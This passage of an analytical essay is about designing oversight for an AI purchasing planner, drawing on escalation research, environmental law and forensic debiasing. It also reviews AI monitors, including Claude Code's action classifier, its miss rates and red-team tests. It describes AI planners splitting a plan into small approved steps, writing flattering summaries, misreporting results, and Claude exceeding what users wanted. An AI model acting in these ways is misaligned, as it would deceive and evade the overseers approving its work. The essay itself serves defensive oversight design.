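#### Rare violations and late alarms

False alarms matter more when violations are rare. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that keeps a record of suspicious activity across conversations, because an attacker can split a harmful job among many of them. When harmless conversations were 100 times as common as attacks, this monitor caught 85.0% of attack campaigns while refusing 4.30% of harmless conversations. A monitor without that record had to refuse 9.01% of harmless conversations to catch as many.

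A record can also reveal the problem too late. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applied a sequential test to recorded runs of AI agents, each followed for up to four tasks. One version of the test stopped 31 of 48 attacked runs, after 2.68 tasks on average, and raised no false alarms on 48 normal runs. By then an average of 1.56 violations had occurred, and stopping prevented only 0.44 more per run. In longer runs, the test could prevent more violations, but it would also have more chances to raise a false alarm.

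### Weighing the record's benefit against its harm

A designer can compare the danger of escalation with the danger of missing an incremental plan by estimating what each would cost over the life of a project. On those grounds alone, the designer should withhold the record if:

*r* × *e* × *F* > *q* × *d* × *U*

On the left, *r* is the chance that the plan is failing, *e* is how much seeing the record raises the chance that an approver wrongly continues it, and *F* is the loss from that mistake. On the right, *q* is the chance that the planner is carrying out an incremental plan, *d* is how much seeing the record raises the chance of catching it, and *U* is the loss from missing it.

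Suppose one project in five is failing and the record raises the chance of wrongly continuing by 20 percentage points, so that *r* and *e* are both 0.2. Suppose also that one project in a thousand contains an incremental plan and the record raises the chance of catching it by 50 percentage points, as in the first calculation. The left side is 0.04*F* and the right side is 0.0005*U*, so showing the record is worthwhile when *U* is more than 80 times *F*.

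For the failing software link, the last $1 million payment has an expected return of $500,000, so *F* is $500,000. On these figures, the purchasing company should show the record only if an unapproved sole supplier would cost it more than $40 million. But that result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | The record pays once *U* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 80 × *F* |
| The record adds 5 points to wrong continuation, not 20 | 20 × *F* |
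| The record adds 10 points to detection, not 50 | 400 × *F* |
| One project in 100 contains an incremental plan | 8 × *F* |
| One project in 10 contains an incremental plan | 0.8 × *F* |

The last row may be closest to the purchasing planner's case, since a planner that looks only for the best price is quite likely to drift towards sole sourcing. If so, the company should show the record if a sole supplier would cost it more than $400,000.

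The formula doesn't count sound plans that approvers reject because something in the record worries them. Hossain and colleagues found that adding the instructions and log lowered approval of harmless requests from 90.0% to 87.5%, though the drop could be due to chance. If the effect is real and about 80% of plans are sound, the condition for showing the record in the first example becomes *U* > 80*F* + 40*L*, where *L* is the loss from rejecting a sound plan. But Zhang and colleagues found that a longer memory reduced wrongful interruptions, which would make the record worth showing at a lower *U* than the original formula requires.

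Some records may also make approvers less likely to continue a failing plan. The link's five failed forecasts, for example, should have this effect. If the effect is stronger than the influence of earlier beliefs and approvals, *e* is negative and, on these terms, the company has no reason to hide the record.

Researchers have better evidence for *d* than for the other chances in the formula, because they can build test cases and count how many a checker catches. The estimates still range from almost nothing in *SafetyDrift* to 87 points in *LatentRiskBench*, and nearly all come from tests in which violations are far more common than they would be in ordinary work.

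None of this work measures *e* for approvers who see a record over many planning cycles. In the escalation experiments, nearly everyone knew the project's past. The multi-round test described earlier would measure *e* for AI evaluators by comparing them with and without a file.

The studies do not provide a usable value of *q* either. The nearest figure comes from a four-week audit of one company's AI marketing agent, in which Cong and colleagues reported an unresolved violation rate of 61%. This is a share of risky runs, not of all runs, so it does not show how often an ordinary project goes wrong. It also includes breaches of any company policy, and only some of those would be incremental plans.

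A company could estimate *r* from its old projects by counting how many failed, and *F* from what it spent on them after the bad news arrived. *q* is harder to estimate, because an incremental plan that nobody noticed looks like a series of ordinary approvals in the files.

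## Which parts of the record should approvers see?

Approvers should see what the approved steps have changed in total, how that total compares with the mandate, which proposals earlier approvers refused, and how often the planner's forecasts came true. They can usually do without past praise, past scores and the sum already spent. The form of the record also matters, because a full log can make the figure an approver needs hard to find, and a planner that summarises its own past can leave that figure out.

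### Sorting the record

The actions and their effects are the easiest part of the record to decide about. Approvers need them, at least as a total, to notice an incremental plan, and bad results give approvers a reason to stop a failing plan.

It is harder to decide whether approvers should see past spending. The $4 million already spent on the link has no bearing on whether to finish it, so the company can leave that figure out. But an approver who doesn't know how much of the link's $5 million budget is left could approve spending beyond it. Anyone who knows the budget and the balance can work out the sum spent, so to hide it completely, the company would have to let a payment system check the budget and report only whether the request fits. That may not be worth the trouble, because the evidence that a large sum makes people continue is weaker than the evidence against optimistic forecasts.

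Because of belief inertia, an early forecast can keep influencing an approver after the results are in, but it is still useful for the approver to know whether the forecast came true. The company can report the planner's accuracy without repeating the planner's arguments. It can say that the planner was right five times out of five about the price comparisons and zero times out of five about the link.

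Past approvals mostly show that somebody agreed. If an approval came with a condition, such as keeping two other suppliers under contract, the company should move that condition into the mandate, where later approvers will find it. Refusals are more useful, because they can show that a planner keeps rewording the same proposal. For this reason, Anthropic's Claude Code counts blocked actions, and it stops and consults the user after three in a row or 20 in a session.

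Showing refusals, though, could lead AI approvers to reject a proposal that has improved. Yao and colleagues found that the verdicts on similar past cases strongly influence these approvers. The approver should therefore see what the planner changed since the last refusal.

In the table, "evidence" means that an experiment or a working system bears fairly directly on the answer, and "inference" means that the answer is a reasonable guess from related findings.

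| Part of the record | Does it feed escalation? | Does detection need it? | What to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and their effects | Probably not (inference) | Yes (evidence) | Totals since the start |
| Sum already spent | Perhaps (mixed evidence) | No (inference) | Nothing |
| Spending against the approved limit | Perhaps, since it reveals the sum spent (inference) | Yes (inference) | What is left, or an automatic check |
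| The original case and early forecasts | Yes, in people (evidence) | Seldom (inference) | Measurements that are still valid |
| Accuracy of past forecasts | Probably the reverse (inference) | Sometimes (inference) | A score for each kind of forecast |
| Past approvals and praise | Yes, in AI approvers (evidence); less clear in people | Seldom (inference) | Conditions only |
| Past refusals | No, but they may cause unfair refusals (inference) | Yes, for resubmitted proposals (inference) | The refused proposals and what has changed |
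| The evaluator's own earlier judgements | Probably (inference) | No (inference) | Nothing, to that evaluator |

The planner's reasons for each step can still reveal its purpose, so a separate checker should read them while the approver judges without them.

### What Claude Code's classifier gets wrong

In Claude Code, for example, the classifier that approves actions reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. A fast filter checks each action first. If it flags the action, the model rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding.

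Anthropic tested the complete system on three sets of actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. That 17% is nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the real cases, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, which would soon annoy users.

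In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Sometimes it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one. The engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

This is useful evidence against showing past approvals, because it comes from real sessions, not an experiment designed to produce the error. But the engineers can't simply leave out the approvals that mislead the classifier, because they are in the user's messages, which are also the only statement of what the user wants. A company can avoid this problem by keeping the mandate in its own document and recording one-off approvals elsewhere. For example, the mandate could give the planner lasting permission to move orders between existing suppliers,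 while the approval of last quarter's move would permit only that move.

Adding the right facts can improve the same classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic the attacks that succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public and what unsaved work it held. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

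These were facts about the present state, which the classifier could not have learned from the agent's account of its work. For the purchasing company, the equivalent would be a current list of suppliers who can make the component.

### Does a longer record make approvers worse?

The classifier did worse when it also read the agent's prose and the command results. Anthropic's engineers think a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to present its actions favourably. Their test changed the length and the content together, so it can't separate these explanations.

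A later experiment gives some evidence about length. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in which Claude asked permission for its actions. Partway through, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

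Anthropic sells the product that did best in this comparison, and the testers were not protecting their own work. Their decline is also weak evidence about long files, because they were answering one request after another rather than studying a history. It suggests that people stop paying attention when they approve too often. The head of purchasing, who sees one plan a quarter, has less reason to worry about this than someone who supervises an agent minute by minute.

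For AI judges, the steady rate suggests that a longer transcript does little harm if it contains only instructions and commands. Together, this and the earlier result suggest that the content of the extra text is more of a problem than its length. But the two results come from different tests of one classifier, and the sessions may be much shorter than two years of purchasing records. A direct test would give a judge the same few important facts among 10, 100 or 1,000 routine entries and measure how often it noticed them.

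### Logs, summaries and their authors

A raw log is complete, and a company should keep one for investigations. But for an approver to read, it has most of the faults already described. It contains the old praise and the planner's arguments, and it leaves the approver to do the adding up. Without that step, the rule-based checker in LatentRiskBench missed most violations.

A summary is shorter, but somebody has to decide what goes into it. Consider two summaries of the purchasing planner's first five quarters:

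- "Five successful adjustments have lowered the average price, and the ordering link is close to completion."
- "Northfield's share has risen from 20% to 70%, one rival has closed its production line, and the link has missed five deadlines."

Both are accurate, apart from some optimism about the link. An approver who reads the first would probably approve another adjustment, while one who reads the second would probably ask where the adjustments are leading. If the planner writes the summary, it chooses which of these the approver reads, and so controls *v* in the notation used earlier.

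A planner can write reassuring summaries without being dishonest. A company that keeps the planners whose proposals succeed will tend to keep those that write such summaries, just as it will tend to keep those that split their plans. A planner may also describe each move as minor because it was a small change from the quarter before.

Claude Code has a related problem when its main agent delegates part of a job to a subagent. In the subagent's transcript, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's message would normally be, so every task looks as though the user authorised it. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates the task, while it is still clear that an AI chose it. A planner's summary can gain false authority in the same way if it goes into the approver's file under a heading such as "Background".

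Having a different AI write the summary helps only if it works from something better than the planner's reports. If it reads five quarters of cheerful notes, it may well write a cheerful summary. It would do better with the actions, payments and measured results, without the planner's explanations. A simple program is safer still for anything the company can count, because it can copy Northfield's share from the sales system and the remaining budget from the accounts without adding flattering words. Some facts, such as a supplier's hint that it may leave the market, don't fit into a program, so the figures will often need a short written note, which should name its author.

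### A ledger for the purchasing planner

A cumulative ledger sets the total effect of all approved steps beside the mandate. Suppose the company had four other suppliers at the start, and Northfield charges 4% less than they do. At the start of the sixth quarter, when the planner proposes moving another 10% of orders and paying the last $1 million for the link, the ledger would read:

| Measure | At the start | Now | If approved | Mandate |
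|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield's share of orders | 20% | 70% | 80% | Only the board may approve 100% |
| Average price (start = 100) | 100 | 98.0 | 97.6 | Lower costs |
| Other suppliers able to make the component | 4 | 3 | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| Link budget remaining | $5 million | $1 million | $0 | Never below $0 |
| Orders lost by the link | – | 1 in 10 | None, on a forecast of a kind that has failed 5 times out of 5 | Deliveries on time |

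The proposal reads only "move 10% of orders at a lower price". The ledger shows that the company has given up most of its independence from Northfield for a 2% saving, and that two more moves after this one would make Northfield the sole supplier. The ledger includes the saving because a list of harms alone would make almost any long project look bad.

The third row is the most important and the easiest to omit. Nobody wrote "keep other suppliers in business" into the mandate, because at the start nobody thought those suppliers were in danger. A ledger that covers only the mandate's stated limits would leave this row out. At each review, somebody other than the planner could add a row for anything that has changed a lot since the start and would be hard to reverse.

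The "At the start" column must also stay fixed. If the company resets it every year, or when it installs a new version of the planner, the ledger will have the same shifting baseline it is supposed to reveal. When the board approves a real change of direction, the company can add a second starting point beside the old one.

A structured note improved Zhang and colleagues' checker, which is some evidence that AI checkers benefit from this kind of account. But the note recorded permissions and finished work on a phone, not business totals, and the experiment did not involve a failing project. The claim that a ledger would avoid escalation is therefore an inference. A ledger leaves out the praise and the old arguments, but a long row of savings might still encourage an approver to continue.

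### Would you approve all these steps as one proposal?

In every cycle, an approver can use the ledger's figures to ask whether they would approve everything so far, plus this step, as one proposal. In the sixth quarter, the head of purchasing would then be considering a rise in Northfield's share from 20% to 80%, rather than just the latest 10-point step. Many managers would take a proposal that close to sole sourcing to the board.

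Even a perfectly consistent approver can accept moves one at a time but reject them as a group, because people and programs ignore small costs. Suppose each move saves $30,000 a year and adds $40,000 a year to the expected cost of supply failures, but approvers disregard any risk worth less than $50,000. Each of the eight moves then appears to save money. Together they save $240,000 a year but add $320,000 in expected costs, which is too much to disregard.

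The classifier in Anthropic's Claude Code applies the same idea on a small scale. When an agent chains several commands together, the classifier judges them as a single action. If the agent writes a program to a file and runs it later, the classifier judges what the program does, because the command to run it may look harmless.

But the question is a bad guide to failing projects. As a single proposal, the link costs $5 million to save at most $2 million, so nobody would approve it. Yet the last payment would be worth making if the link's chance of success were three in four, as in the earlier example.

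The solution is to use the question to determine who makes the decision. If the steps so far add up to something that would have needed the board's approval at the start, the matter goes to the board. The board then compares the remaining options on future costs and benefits alone. It might let the company finish the link, or even keep Northfield as the main supplier, but it would know what the steps added up to when it chose.

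### How European law treats split projects

Environmental law has long used the single-proposal question in much this way, to decide when a project needs a fuller review. A 1985 EU directive required member states to assess projects before allowing them if they were likely to have significant effects on the environment. For some kinds of project, states could set a size below which no assessment was needed. Ireland chose 70 hectares for new forests, 50 for extracting peat and 100 for land reclamation.

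The European Commission took Ireland to court, partly because a developer could avoid an assessment by dividing a large project into small ones. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) agreed, ruling that Ireland had exceeded its discretion by setting thresholds for projects without making sure that developers couldn't defeat the directive's purpose by splitting them.

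Ireland objected that the Commission had not proved any actual abuse. The CJEU answered that the Commission did not have to, because the fault was in the wording of Ireland's rules and the directive aimed to prevent damage. By the same reasoning, a company can start keeping a total for an AI planner without first catching it splitting a plan on purpose.

The forestry rule already included a kind of ledger. Officials had to count any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years as part of each new forest's area. That still left a gap, because several developers could plant next to each other while each stayed under 70 hectares. A company that runs several AI planners would leave the same gap if it kept a separate total for each of them, and a planner could get around a three-year limit by waiting long enough between changes. The total should include every change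 to the same thing, such as Northfield's share, regardless of who proposes it or how long the changes take.

Land clearance in the Burren, an area of rare limestone landscape, shows how small the individual steps can be. A survey found 59 new sites covering 256 hectares, an average of just over four hectares each. Ireland pointed out that the total was tiny beside the Burren's 30,000 hectares, but the court considered the clearances, taken together, likely to have significant effects. Even after the steps are added up, somebody still has to judge whether the total is large.

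Someone also has to check the total in time. At Clonfinane Bog, peat extraction began in 1994 on an area below the threshold. When somebody asked in 1996 whether the work needed an assessment, the extraction already covered more than 50 hectares.

### Connected actions in American law

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Federal regulations used to require agencies to consider "connected actions" together, including interdependent parts of a larger action that depended on it for their justification.

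A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, applied this rule in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014). A gas company had upgraded the eastern part of a pipeline in four projects, adding about 185 miles of new pipe, and had applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) separately for each. FERC reviewed the projects one by one. When it studied the third, it ignored the other three, although one was already under construction and FERC was already considering applications for the other two. The court held that FERC had unlawfully divided its review.

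FERC argued that each project added capacity the company had sold under separate contracts. The D.C. Circuit looked instead at whether the projects had sensible endpoints and would be useful on their own. It found that FERC had shown neither, because gas entering at one end passed through every new section on its way out.

The early steps also made the later ones more attractive. The first project added 350,000 units of daily capacity with about 130 miles of pipe, while the third added 636,000 with 40 miles, about six times as much capacity per mile. Similarly, the software link becomes more valuable as Northfield's share grows, so the company should treat the orders and the link as connected, even though the head of purchasing receives them as separate requests.

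FERC had every application in its own files but wrongly left them out of its analysis, so giving an approver access to the record is not enough unless someone is also required to assess it as a whole. The ruling also came too late to change much. The company had built the upgrades by 2013, and Judge Brown of the D.C. Circuit wrote in a separate opinion that the finding about splitting could lead only to a fuller study of the projects' combined effects, because several of them were already finished.

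A test of independent usefulness would miss some problems. Each move of orders to Northfield saves money even if no other move follows, so a court might well call it a separate project. The problem shows up in the total. The American regulations separately required FERC to study cumulative effects, which it had also failed to do. Approvers should therefore ask both whether the steps depend on each other and what their combined effect is.

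#### After the changes of 2025

The doctrine has weakened since then. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its NEPA regulations, including the definition of connected actions, in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), which took effect that April. A final rule of the same name (2026) confirmed the withdrawal. Agencies now work from the statute, the Supreme Court's reading of it and their own procedures.

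In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the Supreme Court considered an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The Court held that the agency approving the railway did not have to study the extra drilling and refining that might follow, because those were separate projects over which the agency had no authority. It also told lower courts to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about which effects to study.

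The ruling still allows some projects to be considered together. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site, notes the Court's example of a ski resort with houses going up next door at the same time. But challengers now have a harder task. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, counted four claims about connected actions in the federal appeals courts that year, three of them after the ruling, and the challengers lost all four. In two of the three later cases, the agency had no authority over the other facility. In the third, the court accepted the agency's view that replacing some compressors was a separate project.

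Cumulative effects remain a somewhat better ground for a challenge. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of dozens of decisions, found that agencies won over 80% of them. Agencies could still lose if they ignored obviously adjacent projects or did not analyze cumulative effects at all. The firm expects this risk to shrink because agencies' new procedures no longer expressly require that analysis. *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon*, a critical legal commentary, argues that the *Seven County* ruling is eroding the study of cumulative effects.

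The Court had a practical reason for drawing a narrower boundary. The railway's environmental study already ran to more than 3,600 pages, and more than three years after the agency approved the railway, construction had not begun. An approver who had to consider every decision connected with a purchase would have the same problem, since almost everything a company buys affects something else.

Somebody therefore has to decide which steps count as one proposal. American courts now largely leave that to the agency, which is at least separate from the company that wants to build. In a planning cycle, the planner would often decide by default when it chose what to put in each proposal. The people who write the mandate can prevent this by listing at the start the totals that matter, such as any one supplier's share of orders, and requiring every proposal that affects a total to count towards it.

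## When should the record be shown, and to whom?

An approver should judge a plan on its present merits and write that judgement down before reading the record. If the record then raises a doubt, the approver should be free to change an approval to a refusal, but changing a refusal to an approval should require a second person. Important plans need two evaluators, one who never sees the record and one who reads all of it, because a manager who has followed a project for two years can't set aside what they know about it.

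### Judging first and reading second

Forensic scientists have worked out a procedure of this kind in some detail. A fingerprint examiner has to compare a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print, so the examiner must see the print at some point. But an examiner who sees the print before studying the mark may begin to find its features in a smudged mark.

Something like this happened after the Madrid train bombing, when senior FBI examiners were "100%" certain that a fingerprint belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon who had nothing to do with it. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) lists several causes of the error. The examiners compared the two prints without first analysing each one alone, and the colleagues who checked the match already knew the verdict.

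Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a method called linear sequential unmasking to prevent such errors. It works in this order:

1. A case manager removes information that the examiner doesn't need, such as the suspect's criminal history.
2. The examiner analyses the crime-scene mark alone, documents the analysis and states how confident they are in it.
3. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and makes the comparison.
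4. The examiner may revise the original analysis, but only within limits, and has to document every change.

An older version of the method allowed unlimited changes as long as the examiner documented them. Dror and colleagues thought this too loose, because a documented change can still come from bias. They suggested capping the number of changes, or letting examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. Another option was to make the limit depend on confidence. An examiner could revise a tentative judgement fairly easily, but changing a confident one would trigger a blind review by someone else, or the laboratory could forbid the change.

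In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) extended the method to any decision that experts make from several pieces of information. The expert starts with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5. They give the crime-scene sample the lowest score for biasing power and treat it as fully relevant. Another examiner's decision about the same sample scores 4 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance, so the analyst should not see it. An old approval in the purchasing file is similar information.

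### Does judging first protect the final verdict?

There is good evidence that context misleads experts. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The evidence that showing experts information in a better order solves the problem is much weaker.

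*Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people, most without experience of such work, assessed how likely a fictional sex offender was to reoffend. They filled in a standard risk scale, which put his risk below average, and then said whether their own assessment would match it. Some also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim, either before or after filling it in.

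| What participants saw | Share who departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|
| Only the facts the scale needs | 48% |
| Everything at the start | 76% |
| The extra details after the scale | 72% |

Nearly all the departures were upward. The difference between 76% and 72% could easily be chance, so the delay gave the final verdict little or no protection.

*Blind to the Truth?*, a later experiment with 467 participants, found a similar result when people judged whether a victim's statement was credible. Context didn't affect their scores on four standard criteria, but it strongly affected their final judgement, and showing the context later did not help.

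Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who defend the method, objected that it requires examiners never to see irrelevant information, whereas the experiment only delayed showing it. They also pointed out that participants learned the correct score before giving their final view, which wouldn't happen in real work. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that psychologists who assess offenders often have no clear rule about what is irrelevant, and that telling everyone the score gave them the same starting point. They agreed that researchers still need to test experts and to test the method's other parts, such as documenting changes.

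The published counts from the first experiment are more encouraging. Of the 209 participants who filled in the scale before seeing any extra details, 79% did so correctly, compared with 68% of the 99 who saw everything at the start. This is only borderline evidence, and the experiment was not designed to test for this difference. But it fits the idea that judging first keeps the extra details from influencing the first judgement, even though people abandon that judgement later. If so, a company should give the first judgement some weight of its own instead of treating it as a draft.

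Judging first has a risk too. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which students playing jurors tended to stick to an earlier tentative verdict. Some of them would have reached the same verdict anyway, but people may also feel they have to defend a judgement they have written down. Similarly, AI models change an answer less often when they can still see it. An approver who has just approved a plan before seeing the record may therefore be slow to notice what the record reveals about the plan.

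Other critics think that withholding context makes decisions less accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Thompson, who used a mathematical model to show that irrelevant information can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person if it lowers the examiner's threshold for declaring a match. This reply only partly applies to AI plans, because much of a plan's record is relevant. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* found that, in cases of a single gunshot wound, people changed their autopsy-based conclusions to fit the context, whether they saw the autopsy or the context first. They may have been right to do so, since an autopsy alone often can't show whether such a wound was suicide or murder. An approver judging a series of small moves to one supplier is in a similar position, because most of the relevant evidence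 is outside the latest proposal.

### A two-stage approval for the purchasing planner

The forensic experiments suggest that late information will usually sway the final verdict. An approver wants this to happen when the record reveals an incremental plan, but not when it contains a tempting reason to keep paying for a failing one. A company can allow for both by treating the two directions differently:

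1. Somebody other than the planner prepares a short file with the proposal, the mandate, the present facts, and the costs and benefits from now on.
2. The approver writes down a verdict, a reason and a level of confidence.
3. The system locks that entry and opens the cumulative ledger, the list of refused proposals and the planner's forecasting scores.
4. The approver may change "approve" to "refuse" or "send to the board" at once. To change "refuse" to "approve", the approver has to write down what in the record justifies it, and a new reviewer has to agree after reading the short file and that reason.

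Suppose the head of purchasing follows these steps in the sixth quarter. The short file shows that Northfield would go from 70% to 80% of orders at a lower price. The mandate permits this, so the head of purchasing approves it with 75% confidence. The ledger then shows that Northfield started with 20% and that one rival has closed its production line, so the head of purchasing sends the proposal to the board.

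According to the file, finishing the software link would cost $1 million and have a one-in-four chance of saving $2 million. The head of purchasing refuses to approve it. If seeing the record then makes them want to approve it, they have to give someone else their reason in writing, and "we have already spent $4 million" will look like a weak one.

The procedure also works if the short file contains only the planner's forecast. If the planner claims a 90% chance of success, the expected saving is 0.9 × $2 million = $1.8 million, and the head of purchasing reasonably approves. But the planner has scored zero out of five on forecasts about the link, which lets the approver refuse without asking anyone.

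Approvers who can't see a planner's record will sometimes reject sound plans. A proposal might depend on a price forecast that looks too good to be true, even though the planner's five earlier price forecasts were all accurate. The approver would refuse it, and a second reviewer would have to reverse the decision. This would delay a quarterly purchase by a few days, but for an AI agent that asks permission every minute, the company would have to use an automated reviewer.

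The locked entries would also help the company measure how much the record itself makes approvers continue failing plans, which earlier experiments left unknown. The company could count the refusals that approvers wanted to reverse after reading the record, and later check how many of those reversals would have been mistakes. At four decisions a year, collecting enough data would take a long time, but with an AI evaluator the company could run hundreds of old proposals through both stages in an afternoon.

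A larger weakness is that the head of purchasing isn't blind in the first stage, because they remember five quarters of meetings without opening the file. The procedure works as intended only for a newcomer or for an AI evaluator that starts a new conversation each time.

### Stopping rules set before the results

A company can also decide how it will respond to bad results before anybody has a failure to defend. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several techniques for making people more responsive to evidence about a losing course of action. One of the three that worked best was setting minimum targets in advance and requiring a change of policy if the project misses them. The other two were making failure less threatening to the decision maker and judging people on how they decide instead of on how things turn out.

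FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, which it classes as failed. The replication tested accountability, first with the original procedure, which had no effect, and then with a stronger version. This counts against judging people on how they decide, but it is not evidence on whether targets work.

In the experiment with executives and a failing product, rules that the executives set for themselves had little effect, which conflicts with Simonson and Staw's finding on targets. One likely reason is that people struggle to choose an accurate limit for a complicated project, especially if they expect it to succeed. The link's stopping rule should therefore come from the board or an engineer with no stake in the link.

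The rule also has to allow for bad luck. Suppose a sound link would meet its quarterly target 90% of the time, while a hopeless one would meet it 20% of the time by chance. If the company stops at the first miss, it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of wrongly stopping a sound link within five quarters. If it waits for two misses in a row, that chance falls to about 4%, and it still has a 94% chance of stopping a hopeless link in the same period. These figures assume that quarterly results are independent.

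The real link missed every deadline, so under the two-miss rule the company would have stopped paying for it after the second quarter. If spending was even, the company would have spent $1.6 million instead of the $4 million it had spent by the sixth quarter.

A rule in a document may not be enough, because people can ignore it. The payment system could refuse further payments after the second miss until the board lifts the block. Someone other than the planner should also measure the result. If the target is to lose fewer than one order in 100, a planner that reports the losses could meet it by counting late orders as delivered.

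### Two evaluators with separate files

Because people can't forget the record on request, a company can divide the review between two evaluators. One judges the current plan from the short file, without seeing the record. The other reads the whole record and asks where the steps are leading. The plan goes ahead only if neither objects.

Suppose the blind evaluator wrongly objects to 5% of sound proposals and the record reader to 3%. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them objects is:

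1 − (0.95 × 0.97) = 7.85%, or about 7.9%

The combined rate of wrongful stops depends little on how much the two evaluators' mistakes overlap. It ranges from 5% if they always err on the same proposals to 8% if they never do. Over eight sound proposals, though, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is 1 − 0.9215⁸, or 48%, if their mistakes are independent, compared with 34% for the blind evaluator alone.

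The company could cut false alarms to 0.15% by stopping a plan only when both evaluators object. But the blind evaluator has no reason to object to a small move to a cheaper supplier, so its approval would override every warning based on the record.

Letting either evaluator stop the plan reduces the tradeoff between showing and hiding the record. The blind evaluator can't be swayed by old approvals and optimistic forecasts. Suppose that evaluator would stop 70% of payments for failing projects. Even if the record led the other evaluator to approve all of them, the company would still stop 70%. The evaluator who reads the record might also notice an incremental plan.

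Who makes the decisions matters as much as how the work is divided. Dunegan tested separating first and later decisions in a working organisation and found support for it only under some conditions. Loh, Coyte and Cheng, in *Is a fresh pair of eyes always better?*, ran an experiment that suggests why separation can fail. Participants played consultants, some from inside the company and some from outside, who reviewed a losing project after its manager had decided to continue it.

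The internal consultants were less willing than the outsiders to tell top management about their concerns. When top management explicitly asked for concerns, the internal consultants became even less willing to report them and less inclined to disagree with the manager, but the request made no difference to the outsiders. Loh and colleagues explain this as a conflict of loyalty, since being asked to report on a colleague makes it obvious that doing so means acting against a member of your own group. They also cite research on "vicarious escalation", in which people with a strong connection to the original decision maker continue the failing course on that person's behalf.

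A record reader who works for the head of purchasing would therefore be a poor choice. The company could appoint someone from outside the department and send every objection straight to the board, so that no one needs courage to report one. An AI reader has no colleagues to protect, but the engineers shouldn't describe it as a member of the purchasing team, since models can take on the loyalties of the character they play.

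### When the two disagree

The evaluators should reach their verdicts separately rather than discussing the plan until they agree. Quigley-McBride and colleagues explain that examiners who know a colleague's opinion tend to agree with it, so their check provides no independent support. A blind evaluator who hears the record reader's reasons is also no longer blind, and can't serve as the blind evaluator for the next proposal.

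A third person should settle the disagreement, and who that is depends on who objected. If only the blind evaluator objects, the dispute is about whether the plan is worth its future costs. Somebody who knows purchasing and has no part in the project can decide that from the short file. The record reader may add facts, such as how accurate the planner has been on prices, but not past approvals or the money already spent.

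If only the reviewer who read the record objects, the plan probably looks good on its own, and the dispute is about where it leads. The board should decide, because it set the limits that the steps may be getting around. It would need the ledger, and confirming that the latest step saves money would not settle the matter, since nobody disputes that.

With four sound proposals a year, an error rate of 7.85% would send about one case to a third person every three years. An AI agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day would produce about 79 cases a day, and whoever settled them would soon stop reading them carefully. For such fast work, the company could run the blind check on every action and the record check less often, perhaps every 50 actions and before any action that is hard to reverse. The record reader would find some problems up to 49 actions late.

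The company should also track who turns out to be right. If third parties overrule the record reader nine times out of ten, its threshold for objecting may be too low. But a high overrule rate isn't proof of this, because people who are tired of interruptions will overrule sound objections too.

### Fresh eyes and lost knowledge in company audits

Lawmakers have faced a similar choice about auditors, who check a company's accounts every year and may grow too close to its managers. A 2014 European Union regulation normally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firm after at most ten years. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company puts the work out to public tender, or to 24 if it employs two firms jointly. The partners in charge of the audit have to change after at most seven years.

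The regulation also tries to limit the loss of knowledge. The outgoing firm must give its successor access to all relevant information about the company and the latest audit, along with its detailed reports to the company's audit committee from earlier years. The new auditor can therefore learn about the old decisions while remaining independent of them. This arrangement suits the record reader better than the blind evaluator, because those reports contain the previous firm's opinions as well as facts.

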